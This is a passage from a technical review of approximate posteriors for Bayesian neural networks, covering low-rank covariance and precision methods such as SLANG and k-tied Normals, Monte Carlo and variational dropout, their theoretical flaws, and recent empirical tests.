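A low-rank term added to the covariance increases variance along a few directions, whereas one added to the precision reduces it along a few directions. The precision form resembles a Bayesian update, in which training data also reduce variance.

Each step of SLANG draws weights, computes a separate gradient for every example in the minibatch, and adds the outer products of these gradients to $UU^\top$ with a small weight. The sum has rank at most $L$ plus the minibatch size. SLANG keeps its $L$ leading eigenvectors as the new $U$ and corrects $D$ to preserve the diagonal of the precision matrix. It then moves the mean by the gradient multiplied by the new covariance. Because SLANG inverts only $L$ by $L$ matrices, time and memory grow linearly with the number of weights.

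Mishkin and colleagues measured the quality of the approximation in Bayesian logistic regression, where they could compute the best Gaussian with an unrestricted covariance as a reference. In classifying handwritten threes and fives, with 256 weights and 770 training examples, the symmetric KL divergence from the reference was 79% lower with rank 1 than with the best factorised Gaussian, and 94% lower with rank 10. Test NLL barely changed, from 0.138 for the factorised posterior to 0.131 with rank 10 and 0.130 for the reference. On the a1a dataset, rank 10 cut the divergence by 91%, but every method had an NLL of 0.339.

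The neural network results are less clear. With one hidden layer of 50 units and rank 1, SLANG had a lower error than Bayes by Backprop on seven of eight UCI datasets but a better log-likelihood on only five. On MNIST, its test error fell from 2.00% with rank 1 to 1.73% with rank 32, though rank 8 did worse than rank 4. The reported error for Bayes by Backprop was 1.82%. Mishkin and colleagues conclude that existing benchmarks cannot establish the quality of an approximate posterior for deep networks. Their logistic regression results support this, since a large improvement in the approximation barely changed the NLL.

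*Batch, match, and patch* fits a Gaussian by matching the gradients of its log density to those of the target, instead of minimising the KL divergence, and projects the covariance back to diagonal plus low rank after each update. In *Structured Dropout Variational Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) argue that some structured posteriors require a lot of computation and are hard to build into deep convolutional networks, so they put the correlations into dropout noise instead.

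### Fewer numbers than the factorised posterior

Swiatkowski and colleagues went in the opposite direction. Their k-tied Normal distribution keeps all the weights independent but arranges the standard deviations $\sigma_{ij}$ in an $m$ by $n$ table and gives that table a low rank:

$$\sigma_{ij}=\sum_{l=1}^{k}u_{il}\,v_{jl}.$$

The table has $k(m+n)$ free parameters instead of $mn$. After one small matrix product to fill in the table, sampling is the same as for any factorised Gaussian. When $k=1$, the posterior is the matrix-variate Gaussian with diagonal factors that Louizos and Welling used, but no matrix-variate Gaussian can represent it when $k\ge2$.

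| Posterior for a 1,000 by 1,000 layer | Covariance numbers | Can weights correlate? |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted Gaussian | 500,000,500,000 | yes |
| Low-rank plus diagonal, rank 10 (covariance or precision) | 11,000,000 | yes |
| Low-rank plus diagonal, rank 1 | 2,000,000 | yes |
| Matrix-variate, full factors | 1,001,000 | yes |
| Low-rank plus a constant diagonal, rank 1 | 1,000,001 | yes |
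| Factorised | 1,000,000 | no |
| k-tied Normal, $k=2$ | 4,000 | no |
| Matrix-variate, diagonal factors | 2,000 | no |

The idea came from examining trained posteriors. Swiatkowski and colleagues trained ordinary mean-field networks on images and film reviews and decomposed each layer's matrix of standard deviations. A rank-1 matrix explained most of its variation, and a second component explained nearly all the rest. The matrices of means did not have this low-rank structure.

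They then replaced the trained tables with low-rank versions. For a ResNet-18 image classifier on CIFAR-10, rank 2 gave an NLL of 0.503 and an ECE of 0.054, compared with 0.495 and 0.048 for the original. Rank 1 was too crude, with an NLL of 0.658 and an ECE of 0.164.

K-FAC's approximation suggests why a low-rank matrix can approximate a layer's posterior standard deviations. If the layer's inputs and output gradients are roughly independent, the precision of weight $w_{ij}$ is about $N A_{ii}G_{jj}+1/\eta$. Where the data dominate, each standard deviation is the product of one number for its input and one for its output, so the matrix has rank 1. It also has rank 1 where the prior dominates, because the standard deviations are constant. A layer that contains both cases needs a slightly higher rank.

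Tying the standard deviations during training raised the signal-to-noise ratio of their gradients early on. At step 1,000 in an MNIST network, the ratio was about 7,500 for the 2-tied posterior and 4.1 for the mean-field one. The ratios were similar by step 9,000, but the negative ELBO was 1.8 for the 2-tied network and 15.4 for the mean-field one. At the end of training, a 3-tied MNIST network had an NLL of 0.120, compared with 0.133 for the mean-field network, and about half as many parameters in total. On film reviews, tying made accuracy and NLL slightly worse.

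The k-tied family lies inside the factorised family, so it cannot contain a closer approximation to the true posterior. When it scores better, the cause must be easier optimisation or stronger regularisation. ELRG's results support this explanation, since its low-rank terms helped most when the diagonal had no free parameters. The k-tied results show that a layer does not need a million separate variances. They are not evidence against modelling correlations, because Swiatkowski and colleagues compared only factorised posteriors.

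### What a low-rank covariance repairs in linear regression

Harvey and colleagues examine $S=VV^\top+D$ in linear regression, where the exact answer is available. Their version divides the $K$ weights into a group of $k$ and the remaining $K-k$. In the posterior, the first group has an unrestricted covariance, and each remaining weight is a linear function of the first group plus independent noise.

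The KL divergence then splits into two parts that we can minimise separately. The optimum matches the true covariance of the first group and the true dependence of the other weights on it. Only the independent noise is wrong, with variance $1/\Lambda_{rr}$ for each remaining weight $r$, as in the mean-field solution. A low-rank plus diagonal posterior of this kind is exact for $k$ weights and mean-field for the rest. Harvey and colleagues prove that it still overstates the average predictive variance on the training inputs.

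Their version fixes $k$ entries of $D$ at zero, so it is narrower than the general form, although they present it as fully general. The conclusion also holds for the general form. Let $S$ be the best covariance of that form and let $F=\Lambda-S^{-1}$ be the error in its precision. At the optimum, $FV=0$, and $F_{ii}=0$ wherever $D_{ii}>0$, so $SFS=DFD$, which has a zero diagonal. The path $S^{-1}+tF$ runs from $S^{-1}$ at $t=0$ to $\Lambda$ at $t=1$. Along it, each diagonal entry of the inverse is a convex function of $t$ with zero slope at $t=0$. Each entry is therefore at least as large at $t=1$ as at $t=0$, which gives $S_{ii}\le\Sigma_{ii}$ for every weight. The optimum also satisfies $\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda S)=K$, as in any family that allows free rescaling, so when the total weight variance is too small, the predictive variance on the training inputs is too large.

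Harvey and colleagues also study a low-rank covariance that replaces the diagonal term with a tiny constant $\epsilon$ to keep the matrix invertible. They know of no one who uses it in practice. The optimum has the same low-rank part, but the remaining weights now lack their independent noise. If $\epsilon$ is small enough, predictive variance on the training inputs is too low.

The example with 1,024 weights and data along a single direction shows how large both errors are. The true variance along the data is 0.048, and the table gives each approximation's variance at the optimum that Harvey and colleagues derive.

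| Rank $k$ | Low-rank plus diagonal | Low-rank alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean-field) | 0.981 | – |
| 16 | 0.966 | 0.00004 |
| 512 | 0.493 | 0.002 |
| 960 | 0.081 | 0.020 |
| 1,024 (exact) | 0.048 | 0.048 |

With rank 16, the low-rank plus diagonal covariance is almost as inaccurate as the mean-field one. With rank 512, which needs more than half a million numbers for 1,024 weights, its variance is still ten times too large. At the same rank, the low-rank covariance without the diagonal term gives a variance 22 times too small.

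A low-rank *precision* solves the same problem with rank 1. The true precision is the identity plus $20\,uu^\top$, which is SLANG's form. In any linear model, $N$ training examples add at most $N$ directions to the precision, so a rank-$N$ term is sufficient however many weights there are. Harvey and colleagues cite SLANG as an example of the low-rank plus diagonal covariance, but their theorem does not apply to it. For networks with far more weights than steep directions in the loss, the precision is the more natural place for a low-rank term. This may also help explain why ELRG gained so little from adding low-rank terms to a learned diagonal in large networks, where any feasible rank is tiny compared with the number of weights.

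### When the ELBO also sets the noise and signal levels

In practice, researchers rarely know the noise variance in advance, and many learn it by maximising the ELBO. Harvey and colleagues write the model as

$$y=\sigma_f\Phi w+\text{noise},$$

where $\Phi$ holds the features of the training inputs, $\sigma_f$ sets the strength of the signal, and the noise has variance $\sigma_n^2$. For a posterior with mean $m$ and covariance $S$, the values that maximise the ELBO one at a time are

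$$\sigma_n^2=\frac1N\Big(\|y-\sigma_f\Phi m\|^2+\sigma_f^2\operatorname{tr}(\Phi^\top\Phi S)\Big),\qquad \sigma_f=\frac{y^\top\Phi m}{\|\Phi m\|^2+\operatorname{tr}(\Phi^\top\Phi S)}.$$

Both contain $\operatorname{tr}(\Phi^\top\Phi S)$, which is proportional to the predictive variance on the training inputs. If a posterior overestimates this term, maximizing the ELBO attributes the excess to noise in the data and reduces the signal. The estimated signal-to-noise ratio, proportional to $\sigma_f^2/\sigma_n^2$, falls. The prior then has more influence, so the average prediction moves away from the observations. A mean-field posterior has the correct mean if the noise and signal levels are fixed, but not if they are chosen by maximizing the ELBO.

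Harvey and colleagues prove that a single round of updates, even from the correct values, leaves the diagonal and the low-rank plus diagonal posteriors with a higher training error than the exact posterior, so the model can underfit. A low-rank covariance without the diagonal has the opposite effect, even at the same rank. It omits variance, so the noise looks smaller and the signal stronger than they are, and the model overfits.

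To test this, they generated 500 datasets of 20 points each from a Gaussian process with a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, and fitted a linear model with 1,024 random features that closely approximates the process. They varied the rank of the posterior covariance and ran 1,000 rounds of updates on each dataset, starting from the true noise and signal values. The diagonal and low-rank plus diagonal posteriors underestimated the signal-to-noise ratio at every rank below 1,024, while the low-rank posterior overestimated it. The bias shrank as the rank approached 1,024. In an illustration with rank 512, the low-rank plus diagonal posterior was very uncertain even next to the training points. A family of posteriors whose precision matrix is a diagonal plus a rank-20 matrix would have contained the exact posterior in every run.

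The bias also depends on the amount of data. With 100 features, the diagonal posterior's estimate of the signal-to-noise ratio approached the true value as the training set grew to 10,000 points.

Adjusting the temperature can correct the estimate. Tempering the likelihood changes the effective noise variance, which shifts the target ratio in the updates. A cold posterior instead shrinks $S$, and with it the trace in both updates. In the 20-point experiment, either change could bring the low-rank plus diagonal estimate close to the truth at a modest rank if the temperature was well chosen. The right temperature depended on the rank, and Harvey and colleagues could identify it because they had generated the data. With real data, one would have to tune it on held-out examples.

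Learning the prior variance from the data, a technique called empirical Bayes, makes the underfitting worse. For $K$ weights, the value that maximises the ELBO is

$$\tau=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(S)+\|m\|^2}{K}.$$

A diagonal posterior understates the total weight variance $\operatorname{tr}(S)$, so it also understates $\tau$, and the resulting narrower prior pulls the predictions further from the data. The prior standard deviation is also underestimated in Ober's regression with twelve weights.

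For the low-rank covariance alone, learning $\tau$ removed the overfitting in the 20-point experiment, but only because the prior variance collapsed to $\epsilon$. The KL term includes a penalty of about $\tfrac12\log(\tau/\epsilon)$ nats for each of the $K-k$ weights without independent noise, because their posterior is much narrower than the prior. Maximizing the ELBO removes this penalty by making the prior equally narrow. The learned prior variance therefore depends on a constant that Harvey and colleagues added for numerical stability, not on the data.

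## Dropout noise as a posterior over weights

Dropout multiplies each input to a layer by a random factor, usually 0 or 1. This makes the layer's weights depend on one another without the need to store a covariance matrix. Since 2015, several papers have treated these factors as draws from a variational posterior, which would turn a network trained with dropout into a Bayesian neural network with almost no extra computation.

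### Random inputs as random weights

Take a layer with $K$ inputs and $Q$ outputs, a fixed $K$ by $Q$ matrix $\Theta$, and one random factor $\xi_i$ with mean 1 for each input. The layer multiplies every input by its factor and then applies $\Theta$:

$$b_j=\sum_i (a_i\xi_i)\,\Theta_{ij}=\sum_i a_i\,(\xi_i\Theta_{ij}).$$

Moving the brackets leaves the output unchanged, but the right-hand side describes a layer with noiseless inputs and random weights $W_{ij}=\xi_i\Theta_{ij}$. In matrix form,

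$$W=\operatorname{diag}(\xi)\,\Theta,$$

where $\operatorname{diag}(\xi)$ has the factors on its diagonal. Each factor scales one row of $\Theta$, which holds all the weights leaving one input.

Since $\Theta$ is fixed, it comes outside the covariance:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(W_{ij},W_{i'j'})=\Theta_{ij}\,\Theta_{i'j'}\,\operatorname{Cov}(\xi_i,\xi_{i'}).$$

If the factors are independent with variance $\alpha$, weights in different rows are independent. Two weights in the same row have covariance $\alpha\,\Theta_{ij}\Theta_{ij'}$ and variances $\alpha\Theta_{ij}^2$ and $\alpha\Theta_{ij'}^2$, so their correlation is exactly $+1$ or $-1$. For example, let

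$$\Theta=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\-1&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad \alpha=0.25.$$

Listing the weights in the order $W_{11},W_{12},W_{21},W_{22}$, their covariance matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0.5&0&0\\0.5&1&0&0\\0&0&0.25&-0.75\\0&0&-0.75&2.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

The weights in the top row of $\Theta$ have correlation $0.5/(0.5\times1)=1$, and those in the bottom row have correlation $-0.75/(0.5\times1.5)=-1$. When Nguyen and colleagues describe dropout posteriors as mean-field, they mean that the noise factors are independent, not that all the weights are.

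These correlations do not affect the variance of any single output of the layer, because output $j$ depends only on column $j$, whose weights are independent of each other. For the input $a=(1,1)$, the outputs have variances 0.5 and 3.25, the same as if all four weights were independent. The correlations change only the covariance between the two outputs, from 0 to $-0.25$.

In linear regression with several outputs, the true posterior correlates only weights entering the same output, whereas independent dropout noise correlates only weights leaving the same input. Such noise therefore cannot correct the errors that a factorised posterior makes in that model. In a hidden layer, the covariance between outputs does matter, because the next layer combines them. Correlated noise would also make weights leaving different units dependent.

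Dropout noise also gives $W_{ij}$ a standard deviation of $\sqrt\alpha\,|\Theta_{ij}|$, which is proportional to the size of its mean, so a weight with mean zero has no uncertainty. In a linear model with a zero-mean Gaussian prior, if the data contain no information about a weight, its true posterior has mean zero and the same width as the prior. Dropout noise can match that width only by moving the mean away from zero.

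### Monte Carlo dropout

*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) interprets ordinary binary dropout as variational inference. Dropout at rate $p$ multiplies each input by a noise factor that is 0 with probability $p$. Most implementations divide the remaining inputs by $1-p$, which keeps the mean of the noise at 1 and gives it a variance of $\alpha=p/(1-p)$. A rate of 0.2 corresponds to $\alpha=0.25$, and a rate of 0.5 to $\alpha=1$.

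Their derivation connects the ELBO to the usual training objective in three steps.

1. Estimate the expected log-likelihood with one random set of factors, or mask, per training example. This is what dropout training already does.
2. Approximate the KL divergence between the dropout posterior and a Gaussian prior by a penalty on the squared entries of $\Theta$.
3. Divide by the number of examples $N$ and by the noise precision $\tau$, the inverse of the observation noise variance. For regression, the result is the average squared error plus weight decay.

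On this interpretation, a network trained with dropout and weight decay has already fitted an approximate posterior. Gal and Ghahramani derive it for a deep Gaussian process, a stack of Gaussian processes in which the output of one is the input of the next. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same input through the trained network $T$ times with different masks. If the outputs are $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_T$, the prediction is their average $\bar y$, and the variance of a new observation is

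$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\hat y_t^{\,2}-\bar y^2+\tau^{-1}.$$

The part without $\tau^{-1}$ is the predictive variance. The procedure requires no change to the network or its training.

Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and predicted values beyond the end of the data. The predictions were wrong, but the error bars of a ReLU network widened with distance from the data, while those of a tanh network stayed bounded because tanh levels off for large inputs. With tanh networks, dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 gave almost the same uncertainty by the end of training.

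Gal and Ghahramani compared test log-likelihoods on ten regression datasets. On all ten, Monte Carlo dropout did better than Graves's variational method and probabilistic backpropagation, which also fits a distribution over the weights. On the Boston housing data, dropout scored $-2.46$, probabilistic backpropagation $-2.57$ and Graves's method $-2.90$. The same network with a dropout rate of zero, and therefore no model uncertainty, scored $-2.59$. So about 70% of dropout's improvement over Graves's method on that dataset came from something other than its uncertainty estimates.

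### Why a fixed rate ignores the amount of data

A regression with a single weight shows what a fixed dropout rate does to uncertainty. If the weight has mean $\theta$ and noise variance $\alpha$, the expected squared error for an example $(x,y)$ is

$$(y-\theta x)^2+\alpha\,\theta^2x^2.$$

Without weight decay, the best mean is $\theta=\hat\theta/(1+\alpha)$, where $\hat\theta$ is the least-squares estimate. If $\hat\theta=1$ and $\alpha=0.25$, the weight has mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4, regardless of the number of examples $N$. The true posterior's standard deviation shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt N$.

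The same thing happens with many weights. Molchanov, Ashukha and Vetrov (2017), in *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks*, give the optimal means for linear regression as

$$\theta=\big(X^\top X+\operatorname{diag}(X^\top X)\operatorname{diag}(\alpha)\big)^{-1}X^\top y.$$

Duplicating every example doubles each matrix and $X^\top y$, so $\theta$ and the noise stay the same. Weight decay has little effect when there is plenty of data, because Gal and Ghahramani's penalty shrinks as $1/N$.

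A large network can reduce the noise by spreading a signal over many units. In the one-weight example, using 100 identical copies of the input reduces the standard deviation of the prediction at $x=1$ from 0.4 to 0.05. The width of the error bars then depends on the dropout rate and the architecture, but still not on the number of examples.

### Variational dropout

Multiplicative Gaussian noise works about as well as binary dropout if it has the same mean and variance. Kingma and colleagues used this to turn dropout into a variational method with a learnable noise level. They proposed two versions, both with noise of mean 1 and variance $\alpha$.

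- With *independent weight noise*, every weight has its own Gaussian, $W_{ij}\sim\mathcal N(\theta_{ij},\alpha\theta_{ij}^2)$. This is a factorised posterior whose variances are tied to the means. In the two-by-two example, each output keeps its variance, but the covariance of $-0.25$ between them disappears.
- With *correlated weight noise*, one factor multiplies a whole row, as in $W=\operatorname{diag}(\xi)\Theta$.

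Dropout training at a fixed rate only maximises the expected log-likelihood. For this to maximise an ELBO too, the KL term must not depend on $\theta$. Kingma and colleagues showed that only one prior has this property for every weight, the log-uniform prior

$$p(w)\propto\frac{1}{|w|},$$

which is flat on the scale of $\log|w|$. To see why the KL term does not depend on $\theta$, write $w=\theta\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(1,\alpha)$. The entropy of $w$ is the entropy $\mathcal H$ of $\varepsilon$ plus $\log|\theta|$, so

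$$\mathrm{KL}=-\mathcal H(\varepsilon)-\log|\theta|+\log|\theta|+\mathbb E\log|\varepsilon|+\text{const}.$$

The two terms in $\theta$ cancel, leaving only the noise level $\alpha$. One can learn $\alpha$ by maximising the ELBO, with a separate value for each layer, unit or weight.

Learning $\alpha$ corrects the fault in the one-weight regression. For small $\alpha$, the negative KL term is about $\tfrac12\log\alpha$. Setting the derivative of the ELBO to zero gives

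$$\alpha\theta^2=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sum_n x_n^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the observation noise variance. This is the exact posterior variance under a flat prior, and it shrinks as the data accumulate. With several weights and a separate $\alpha$ for each, the same calculation gives the mean-field variances for a flat prior, so the errors caused by ignoring correlations remain.

Kingma and colleagues measured gradient noise, speed and classification error, but not how good the uncertainty estimates were. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, learned noise levels performed as well as or better than fixed ones. The gains were largest in small networks, where the method learned much lower dropout rates. They limited $\alpha$ to at most 1, equivalent to a dropout rate of 0.5, because training got stuck at larger values. Dividing the KL term by 3 in the correlated version gave the lowest errors.

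### Learned noise that removes weights

Molchanov and colleagues removed the limit on $\alpha$ and learned a separate value for every weight. The training difficulty came from the gradient with respect to $\theta_{ij}$, which contains the factor $1+\sqrt{\alpha_{ij}}\,\epsilon_{ij}$, where $\epsilon_{ij}$ is a standard Gaussian number. When $\alpha_{ij}$ is large, this factor is mostly noise. They wrote the weight instead as

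$$w_{ij}=\theta_{ij}+\sigma_{ij}\epsilon_{ij},\qquad \sigma_{ij}^2=\alpha_{ij}\theta_{ij}^2,$$

and trained $\theta_{ij}$ and $\sigma_{ij}$ as separate parameters. The distribution of the weight is the same, but the noisy factor becomes 1.

The KL term decreases as $\alpha$ grows, so it favours noisy weights. If a weight matters little to the fit, its $\alpha$ rises, and its mean must shrink to keep the noise from spoiling the predictions. In the one-weight regression the variance is $\alpha\hat\theta^2/(1+\alpha)^2$. With $\hat\theta=1$, raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 100 reduces the variance from 0.25 to about 0.01 and the mean from 0.5 to about 0.01. Both go to zero as $\alpha\to\infty$. Molchanov and colleagues set a weight to zero when $\log\alpha$ exceeds 3, equivalent to a dropout rate above 0.95.

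| Network and data | Error before | Error after | Reduction in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100, MNIST | 1.64% | 1.92% | 68 times |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 0.80% | 0.75% | 280 times |
| VGG-like, CIFAR-10 | 7.3% | 7.3% | 48 times |

Larger networks that started from random values lost many of their weights before learning anything useful. Molchanov and colleagues avoided this by starting from a network trained in the usual way or by gradually increasing the KL term from zero.

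In another test, they trained on randomly assigned labels. Binary dropout networks memorised the labels, but their method removed every weight and gave the same prediction for every input. When they initialised it with a network that had already memorised the labels, it kept the labels, but its ELBO was lower than that of the network with no weights.

These results are impressive as compression but worrying for uncertainty estimates because, as in over-pruning, the result is a smaller network whose posterior treats the missing weights as zero with certainty.

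### A prior that leaves no posterior

Whether that certainty is an error depends on the true posterior, which usually doesn't exist under the log-uniform prior. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani proved this in *Variational Bayesian dropout* (2018), extending their earlier paper, *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* (2017).

Near zero, the prior has infinite total mass, since

$$\int_{\epsilon}^{\delta}\frac{dw}{w}=\log\frac{\delta}{\epsilon}$$

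grows without limit as $\epsilon$ goes to zero. If the likelihood is continuous and positive at $w=0$, multiplying by it leaves the integral infinite, so no constant can turn prior times likelihood into a probability distribution. Standard networks with sigmoid or ReLU units and the usual likelihoods meet this condition.

This prior is improper, meaning that its total mass is infinite. An improper prior can be harmless if the data make the posterior proper, but here more data do not make it proper. Large weights can also make the posterior improper. In logistic regression with one weight and one observation, $x=1$ and $y=1$, the likelihood approaches 1 as the weight grows, and the prior has infinite mass above any positive number, so the posterior has infinite mass too.

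Truncating the prior at a minimum and maximum $|w|$ makes it proper, but the posterior then depends on those limits. In the same logistic regression, Hron and colleagues' formula gives a posterior mean of about 72 if $|w|$ lies between $10^{-3}$ and $10^{3}$, and about 36,000 if it lies between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{6}$. They showed that the mean can converge to zero, any chosen positive number or infinity, depending on how one widens the range. Widening both ends equally corresponds to using a higher-precision number format on a computer, which Kingma and colleagues had offered as a motivation for the prior.

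Hron and colleagues conclude that variational dropout with this prior is a form of penalised maximum likelihood. Apart from an arbitrary constant, the KL term is finite and depends only on $\mu^2/2\sigma^2$, a weight's squared mean divided by twice its variance. The term increases with this ratio, so it discourages precise weights and can still prevent overfitting. They also derive the exact gradient of the KL term, which makes the polynomial and sigmoid approximations in the earlier papers unnecessary.

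This explains how the method can predict and compress well without a posterior. It also removes the reason for keeping the KL term at full weight, so Kingma and colleagues' factor of 3 is as legitimate as any other. But the spread of the weights no longer approximates that of a posterior, so nobody can check whether it is accurate. This objection does not apply to Gal and Ghahramani's Gaussian prior.

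### A posterior with no volume

Hron and colleagues' other objection applies to dropout with a Gaussian prior too. A layer has $KQ$ weights, but $W=\operatorname{diag}(\xi)\Theta$ contains only $K$ random numbers. In the two-by-two example, every possible weight matrix has the form

$$\begin{pmatrix}s&2s\\-t&3t\end{pmatrix},$$

which describes a plane in a four-dimensional space. The posterior puts all its probability on that plane, while a Gaussian prior gives the plane probability zero. Such a posterior is singular with respect to the prior, and its KL divergence from the prior is infinite.

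With Gaussian noise, the posterior over a layer's weights is singular whenever the layer has more than one output. Correlating the noise factors does not change this, since there are still only $K$ of them. With binary dropout, the posterior is singular even with one output, because the weights can take at most $2^K$ different values.

Adding a little independent Gaussian noise to each weight shows how the KL divergence becomes infinite. With a standard Gaussian prior and added noise of variance $\nu$, each direction outside the $K$-dimensional set contributes

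$$\tfrac12(\nu-1-\log\nu)$$

nats. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has 999,000 such directions. Noise with standard deviation 0.01 then costs about 4.1 million nats, and noise with standard deviation 0.001 about 6.4 million.

Treating only the factors $\xi$ as random and $\Theta$ as ordinary parameters makes the variational problem valid, but it gives a posterior over just $K$ numbers. Its objective does not regularise $\Theta$, which contains all the network's weights, so Hron and colleagues warn of serious overfitting.

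Their remedy starts from the fact that the infinite part is the same for every $\Theta$. It depends on how many directions are missing and not on where the set lies, so subtracting it does not change which $\Theta$ is best. They call what remains the quasi-KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{QKL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb E_q\left[\log\frac{q_S(W)}{p(W)}\right],$$

where $q_S$ is the density of $q$ measured within the set $S$ that contains all its probability. The same limit results from adding ever smaller noise to a binary dropout posterior and from replacing both prior and posterior with values on an ever finer grid. Gal had used both constructions, and Hron and colleagues proved that they agree.

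For binary dropout, the quasi-KL objective has the same gradients as the objective Gal and Ghahramani already used. It therefore makes the derivation rigorous without changing the trained networks or their error bars. Unlike the ELBO, however, it is not bounded by $\log p(D)$, and using it to choose the prior can favour priors that merely suit the dropout family. Hron and colleagues suggest this is why practitioners tune dropout's prior on validation data.

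They leave open whether minimising the quasi-KL divergence gives a good approximation to the true posterior. Their one worked case fits a Gaussian restricted to a $K$-dimensional subspace to an ordinary Gaussian with the same mean. The best fit keeps the $K$ directions with the most variance, as in principal component analysis, and sets the variance in all the others to zero, which is not encouraging for prediction.

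In a linear model, the directions with the most posterior variance are those with the least data. In the regression with 1,024 weights and data along one direction, a posterior restricted to the $K$ directions of greatest variance would have the right variance in those directions and none along the data, the opposite of the mean-field posterior's error there. Dropout's subspace is more constrained, so this example illustrates the restriction but does not predict what dropout networks do.

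### Dropout's error bars in recent tests

Monte Carlo dropout remains a standard baseline. The benchmark in *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation, runs it with 100 forward passes and a dropout rate of 0.5. The benchmark also includes DropConnect, which removes individual weights instead of inputs and so gives a posterior with independent weights. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, notes that dropout is sensitive to the dropout rate, produces similar sub-networks that all come from a single mode of the posterior, and gives too little uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs.

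The most direct recent test is *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik, 2025), which compared a dropout network with a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network sampled with the No-U-Turn Sampler, a self-tuning form of HMC. They fitted each model to 15, 50 or 150 points with one input, leaving a gap in the middle of the data. The Gaussian process and the Bayesian neural network had wider error bars in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The dropout network, with two hidden layers of 32 units and a dropout rate of 0.15, had nearly the same variance everywhere.

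In a two-dimensional version, the dropout network had 10,000 training points and the Gaussian process had 500. The dropout variance was again constant, even inside a hole in the data where the predictions were badly wrong.

This matches the one-weight regression, in which the noise depends on the size of the weights and not on the data. It also matches Foong and colleagues' results, although their proof that there can be no extra uncertainty in a gap in the data covers only networks with a single hidden layer. The test is not a strict measure of faithfulness, because the sampled network used tanh units and a different prior from the dropout network. Even so, it is hard to see the activation function as the reason the variance does not rise in the gap.

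When Djupskås and colleagues combined dropout networks trained from different random starts, the error bars did widen in the gap, where the networks had no data and their predictions differed most. Training without dropout brought the combined error bars even closer to those of the Bayesian methods, which suggests that the useful uncertainty came from the different starts.

Other recent studies favour dropout, but on different criteria. In *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026), a study of brain–computer interfaces controlled by imagined movement, Monte Carlo dropout outperformed all the other methods, including deep ensembles, at out-of-distribution detection, but this task tests only how a method ranks inputs.

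Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, proposes a more demanding-sounding criterion, *epistemic calibration*. It requires the variance of the sampled predictions to equal their average squared distance from the true frequency of the label, among inputs with the same distribution of predictions. DropConnect and Monte Carlo dropout scored well on a simplified CIFAR-10 task, which asked whether or not an image belonged to a given class. However, for any set of predictions $\phi$ with mean $\bar\phi$ and any true frequency $P$,

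$$\mathbb E\big[(P-\phi)^2\big]=\operatorname{Var}[\phi]+(P-\bar\phi)^2,$$

so the criterion holds exactly when the mean is right. A single calibrated network with no spread at all would satisfy it. Dropout's good score is therefore evidence about its average predictions and says little about its model uncertainty.

Rankings also change with the task. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) compared fourteen methods on images that many people had labelled, which gives an estimate of the true label frequencies. It measured how well each method identified its *regret*, the part of its error that a perfect model would avoid. Some methods that ranked first on one task ranked last on another, and the ranking by regret had little in common with the rankings for OOD detection and active learning. So if dropout does well at detecting unfamiliar inputs, there is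 little reason to expect it to do well on other tasks.

*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) compares Monte Carlo dropout with an ensemble of ten networks for predicting the outcome of simulated crashes of a car's bumper beam. The ensemble made better predictions, but its error bars contained the correct value less than half as often as they should have. Monte Carlo dropout achieved full coverage with a tenth of the training compute. Its dropout rates were learned rather than fixed, so the noise could adapt to the data. Error bars that are too wide can also give full coverage, and the comparison used only one dataset and one architecture.

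## Correlated and more flexible multiplicative noise

Independent dropout noise makes weights that leave the same input dependent on each other, but not weights that enter the same output. In linear regression, the dependence between weights that enter the same output is the one that matters. Nguyen and colleagues add it by correlating the noise factors, in a method they call Variational Structured Dropout (VSD).

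### Reflecting the noise

VSD keeps the dropout form $W=\operatorname{diag}(\xi)\Theta$, with one random factor for each of the layer's $K$ inputs. The factors still have mean 1, but they now have a joint Gaussian distribution with covariance

$$\Omega=U\operatorname{diag}(\alpha)\,U^\top,$$

where $\alpha$ holds $K$ noise variances and $U$ is an orthogonal matrix, meaning that it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. Learning an orthogonal matrix directly is awkward, so VSD builds $U$ from $T$ Householder reflections,

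$$H_t=I-\frac{2\,v_tv_t^\top}{\|v_t\|^2},$$

each of which mirrors a vector in the plane perpendicular to $v_t$. The entries of $v_t$ can take any values, so ordinary gradient descent can train them. To sample, one draws $K$ independent Gaussian numbers with variances $\alpha_i$, applies the reflections in turn and adds 1 to each result.

Suppose there are two inputs, $\alpha=(0.4,\,0.1)$, and one reflection with $v=(1,\,-1-\sqrt2)$, which mixes the two coordinates equally. Then

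$$U=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Omega=\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0.15\\0.15&0.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two factors now have the same variance and a correlation of 0.6. If both entries of $\alpha$ were 0.25, $\Omega$ would equal $0.25\,I$ for any $U$, and the factors would be uncorrelated. VSD can therefore correlate the factors only if it also learns unequal noise levels.

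Representing every possible covariance can take nearly $K$ reflections. Nguyen and colleagues use one, two or three, and recommend one or two for large networks. With $T$ reflections, $\Omega$ differs from a diagonal matrix by a matrix of rank at most $2T$, so two reflections in a layer with 1,000 inputs give a correction of rank at most 4. Nguyen and colleagues also compute each $v_t$ from the previous one with a small neural layer, which changes how training finds the vectors but does not add to the covariances that $T$ reflections can produce.

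### The weights that result

Column $j$ of $W$ holds the weights entering output $j$. Its distribution is

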